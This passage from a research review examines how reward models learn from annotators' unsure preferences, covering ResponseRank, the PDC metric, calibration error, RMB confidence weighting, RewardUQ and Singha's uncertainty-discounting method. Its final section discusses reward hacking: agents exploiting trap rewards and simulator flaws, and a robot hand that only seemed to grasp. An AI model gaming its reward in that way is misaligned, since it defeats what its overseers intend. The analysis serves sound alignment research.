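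Kaufmann and colleagues ran controls of this kind. In their simulations, shuffling the response times made the reward model notably worse, so the times were useful. But on MultiPref, ranking comparisons in a random order beat their main Bradley–Terry baseline on held-out pairs from the same dataset. That baseline was trained for three passes over the data, and two passes worked better on this test, so the random rankings probably helped by limiting overfitting. The random rankings gave no such benefit on RewardBench 2.

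Another control tested the effect of batch arrangement, because ResponseRank must put comparisons that it ranks against each other in the same training batch. Arranging batches this way for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model raised its accuracy on MultiPref by 0.9 points (p < 0.001), although its loss made no use of preference strength. Training the Bradley–Terry model with the agreement scores as soft labels raised its RewardBench 2 score by 0.5 points, which could be chance. Ranking by the same scores raised it by 3 points, so how much an informative signal helps can depend on the loss.

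### What accuracy misses

The usual test of a reward model is accuracy, which is how often it gives the higher score to the output people chose. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. An unsure answer is often evidence about how far apart the two scores should be, so a model can learn a lot from it without changing which output in any pair scores higher.

Kaufmann and colleagues propose the Pearson Distance Correlation (PDC) to measure what accuracy leaves out. For many random pairs of outputs X and Y, it is

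PDC = correlation between |u(X) − u(Y)| and |û(X) − û(Y)|,

where u is the true utility and û is the reward model's score. A PDC of 1 means the predicted distances are proportional to the true ones, and 0 means the model has learned nothing about them. For example, suppose three answers have true utilities of 0, 1 and 4:

| Reward model | Scores for the three answers | Accuracy | PDC |
|---|---|---|---|
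| Right spacing, different scale | 0, 2, 8 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Wrong spacing | 0, 3, 4 | 100% | 0.14 |
| Right spacing, reversed order | 0, −1, −4 | 0% | 1.00 |

The true distances between the answers are 1, 4 and 3, and the second model's distances are 3, 4 and 1, which gives the correlation of 0.14. The mistake matters when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose an AI system can either give the middle answer for certain or take a 50/50 gamble between the best and the worst. The gamble is worth 2 on average and the middle answer only 1, but a system using the second model's scores would avoid the gamble because that model scores the middle answer at 3. The third model gets every comparison backwards and still has a perfect PDC, so PDC can't replace accuracy.

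The main difficulty is that PDC requires the true utilities, which real preference data doesn't contain. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest training a Bradley–Terry model on a whole dataset and treating its scores as the true utilities when judging models trained on smaller parts of the data. This is reasonable if Bradley–Terry describes the annotators well. But where forced choice makes a near-tie look like a strong preference, as it did in the kidney survey, the Bradley–Terry scores would be far apart, and PDC would penalise a model that had correctly learned from the coin flips.

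Researchers can measure calibration error on real data because the only human data it requires is people's choices. They group a model's predictions by probability, find the difference between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each group, and average these differences, weighted by group size. Suppose a model gives its preferred output a probability of 0.9 in 60 comparisons, and people choose that output 80% of the time. In another 40 comparisons, the model gives its preferred output a probability of 0.6, and people choose it 60% of the time. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.06.

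Doubling every score would leave the accuracy and the PDC unchanged but raise the calibration error to 0.15. Calibration error is therefore a useful check on the scale of the gaps, which doesn't affect PDC. But it is a poor measure of how well a model distinguishes good outputs from bad ones. *RewardUQ* counts each comparison in both directions, because the order of the outputs is arbitrary, so a model that always predicts 50% is perfectly calibrated by that measure.

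The most direct test is to train an AI system on the reward model and see how well it does. Kaufmann and colleagues did this in a simulation of a car merging into traffic. ResponseRank and the Bradley–Terry model ranked almost the same share of test pairs correctly (84.3% and 84.5%), but the car trained with ResponseRank earned a final reward of 12.1, compared with 11.6 with Bradley–Terry. ResponseRank also did better at all three levels of added noise.

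The results were less consistent in other tasks. With no added noise, a simulated walking robot trained with ResponseRank earned less reward on average, even though its reward model was slightly more accurate. The five runs varied too much to show which method was better. These experiments also took preference strengths from the simulators' true rewards, so they show how a good signal can affect training but not whether people provide one.

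### When hard cases count less

One way to handle unsure labels in a test set is to give them less weight. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of more than 18,000 pairs for testing reward models, tried this on the pairs that test helpfulness. The confidence levels came from two large language models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2 72B, instead of people. Each model judged each pair ten times, and the confidence c was the share of the 20 votes that went to the more popular answer. A reward model then scored c for a pair it got right and 1 − c for a pair it got wrong, and the average was its confidence-weighted accuracy.

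A pair with a confidence of 1 therefore counts in full, and a pair with a confidence of 0.5 doesn't count at all, because the score is 0.5 either way. This can change which model wins. Suppose a test has 80 clear pairs with a confidence of 1 and 20 hard pairs with a confidence of 0.6:

| | Clear pairs right | Hard pairs right | Accuracy | Confidence-weighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 76 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 86% | 86% |
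| Second model | 72 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 88% | 83% |

If the hard pairs are near-ties with almost random labels, it makes sense to prefer the first model. But if they are hard because they require number theory, the weighting hides that the second model has learned some.

In the benchmark, all 16 reward models compared scored higher with weighting, and the two that had supplied the votes gained the most, at 4.7 points each. We would expect this if the weighting discounted the pairs that were difficult for those two models. Another model, Eurus-RM-7b, fell from second place to sixth.

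The votes contained some information about difficulty. Human annotators agreed with one another 79% of the time on the pairs with the highest confidence and 66% on those with the lowest. But weighting did not improve the benchmark's predictions of how well reward models would pick the best of five answers in other tests. Zhou and colleagues suspect that weighting made the benchmark too easy.

Weighting test pairs by annotators' confidence is especially risky in a study of unsureness, because the score then depends mostly on pairs that people were sure about. If a reward model learned to ignore unsure answers, the score might not show any accuracy it lost on unsure pairs. Researchers can avoid this by reporting accuracy separately for sure and unsure pairs.

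### The reward model's own uncertainty

A reward model's uncertainty comes from limited data and can fall as annotators become less sure, so checking whether the reward model is uncertain where annotators are unsure is the wrong way to test a model of their unsureness.

One method in *RewardUQ* describes each output by a list of features and calculates how precisely the data determines each feature's weight. Suppose the outputs in each of 100 comparisons differ by one unit on a single feature. If the reward gap is 2 and annotators mostly agree, the standard error of the weight is about 0.31. If the gap is 0 and they split evenly, the standard error is 0.2, so the reward model is more certain when the annotators are less sure. To save computation, *RewardUQ* uses a simpler version that leaves out the size of the gap. In that version, the uncertainty depends only on which outputs people compared,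 so it would be the same if every annotator had chosen at random.

The study compared this method with three others. The first trains 20 small networks on top of a language model and measures how much their scores differ. The second does the same with eight lightly retrained versions of the whole language model, and the third repeatedly switches off random parts of a single model. The researchers trained all four on three preference datasets and tested them on RewardBench. When a model's ranges for the two outputs don't overlap, the main metric rewards it for being right and penalises it for being wrong.

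The feature-based method did best in most settings but did worse than the 20 small networks on one dataset. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that left the language model unchanged did much better when they started from one already trained as a reward model on about 26 million pairs. Larger models also helped, but with diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. The calibration error was usually below 0.1 for all four methods.

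A test of unsure answers should use the same starting model in every condition, since a change of model could easily outweigh the effect of the annotators' answers. *RewardUQ* doesn't test whether unsure answers help. Its reward models learned from ordinary comparisons with a winner and a loser, and it didn't use those models to train an AI system.

### Penalising rewards that annotators dispute

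Annotators' disagreement can also affect what an AI system does after the reward model has been trained. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, makes an agent avoid actions whose value is in doubt. The agent chooses the action with the highest

score = μ / [1 + λ(s_m + s_h) / 2].

Here μ is the agent's average estimate of the action's value, s_m is the spread among its own estimates, s_h is the spread among annotators' ratings, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 2, an action with μ = 4 and s_h = 1 scores only 2, so the agent would prefer an action with μ = 3 on which annotators agree.

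The main experiments used small grids. An agent received a reward of 10 for reaching a goal, lost 0.1 for each step, and gained 4 each time it entered a trap, although the true objective penalised traps. Three simulated annotators rated its actions. On the largest grid, the cautious agent entered traps 274 times in the last 100 rounds of training, while a standard agent entered them about 4,290 times, a reduction of 93.6%.

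Results from a smaller grid show how much each part contributed. A standard agent entered the trap 16.2 times per round. Penalising only the annotators' disagreement reduced this to 9, penalising only the agent's own uncertainty reduced it to 4, and penalising both reduced it to nearly zero. An agent that calculated both kinds of uncertainty but didn't use them in the score entered the trap 13.5 times per round.

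The setting strongly favours the method, because Singha made one annotator's ratings much noisier at the traps than elsewhere, so disagreement marked the places to avoid. The study doesn't include a shuffled control, with the same amounts of disagreement moved to random squares, which would show how much of the benefit came from the location of the disagreement and how much from general caution.

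It is also unclear whether the cautious agent completed its task. On the small grid, its true return was −4.0, exactly what an agent would get by walking all 40 steps without reaching the goal. Its observed return of 9.1 would fit an agent that reached it, so the two figures are hard to reconcile. On the largest grid, its average reward was 1.23, whereas walking straight to the goal would have earned about 8.

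Tests with simulated walking robots leave a similar doubt. Robots trained with standard methods earned returns of about 350, which Singha interprets as a sign that they were exploiting flaws in the simulator. The cautious robot stayed near 110, close to the 108 earned by a separate robot trained to move smoothly. But a robot might also score 110 because it had learned less.

Stronger penalties make excessive caution more likely. At λ = 20, a spread of just 0.2 in annotators' ratings would reduce the score of an action worth 10 to 3.3, so the agent would choose an undisputed action worth 4 instead. Singha reports that agents explored less and earned lower returns when λ was above 10.

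The formula has another problem when values are negative. With λ = 2, an undisputed action worth −2 scores −2, but an action worth −3 scores −1 if annotators' ratings have a spread of 2. The agent would then choose the worse action because annotators disagreed about it. Reward models trained on comparisons have no natural zero, so adding a constant to every score could turn the penalty for disagreement into a bonus, or a bonus into a penalty. Subtracting a multiple of the spread from the value would avoid this.

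Whether a penalty on disagreement helps also depends on why annotators disagree. If half of them love detailed answers and half hate them, a chatbot trained with the penalty would move towards answers that nobody minds, instead of giving either half what it wants. If annotators all make the same mistake, there is no disagreement to penalise, so the robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object would probably have kept its full reward.
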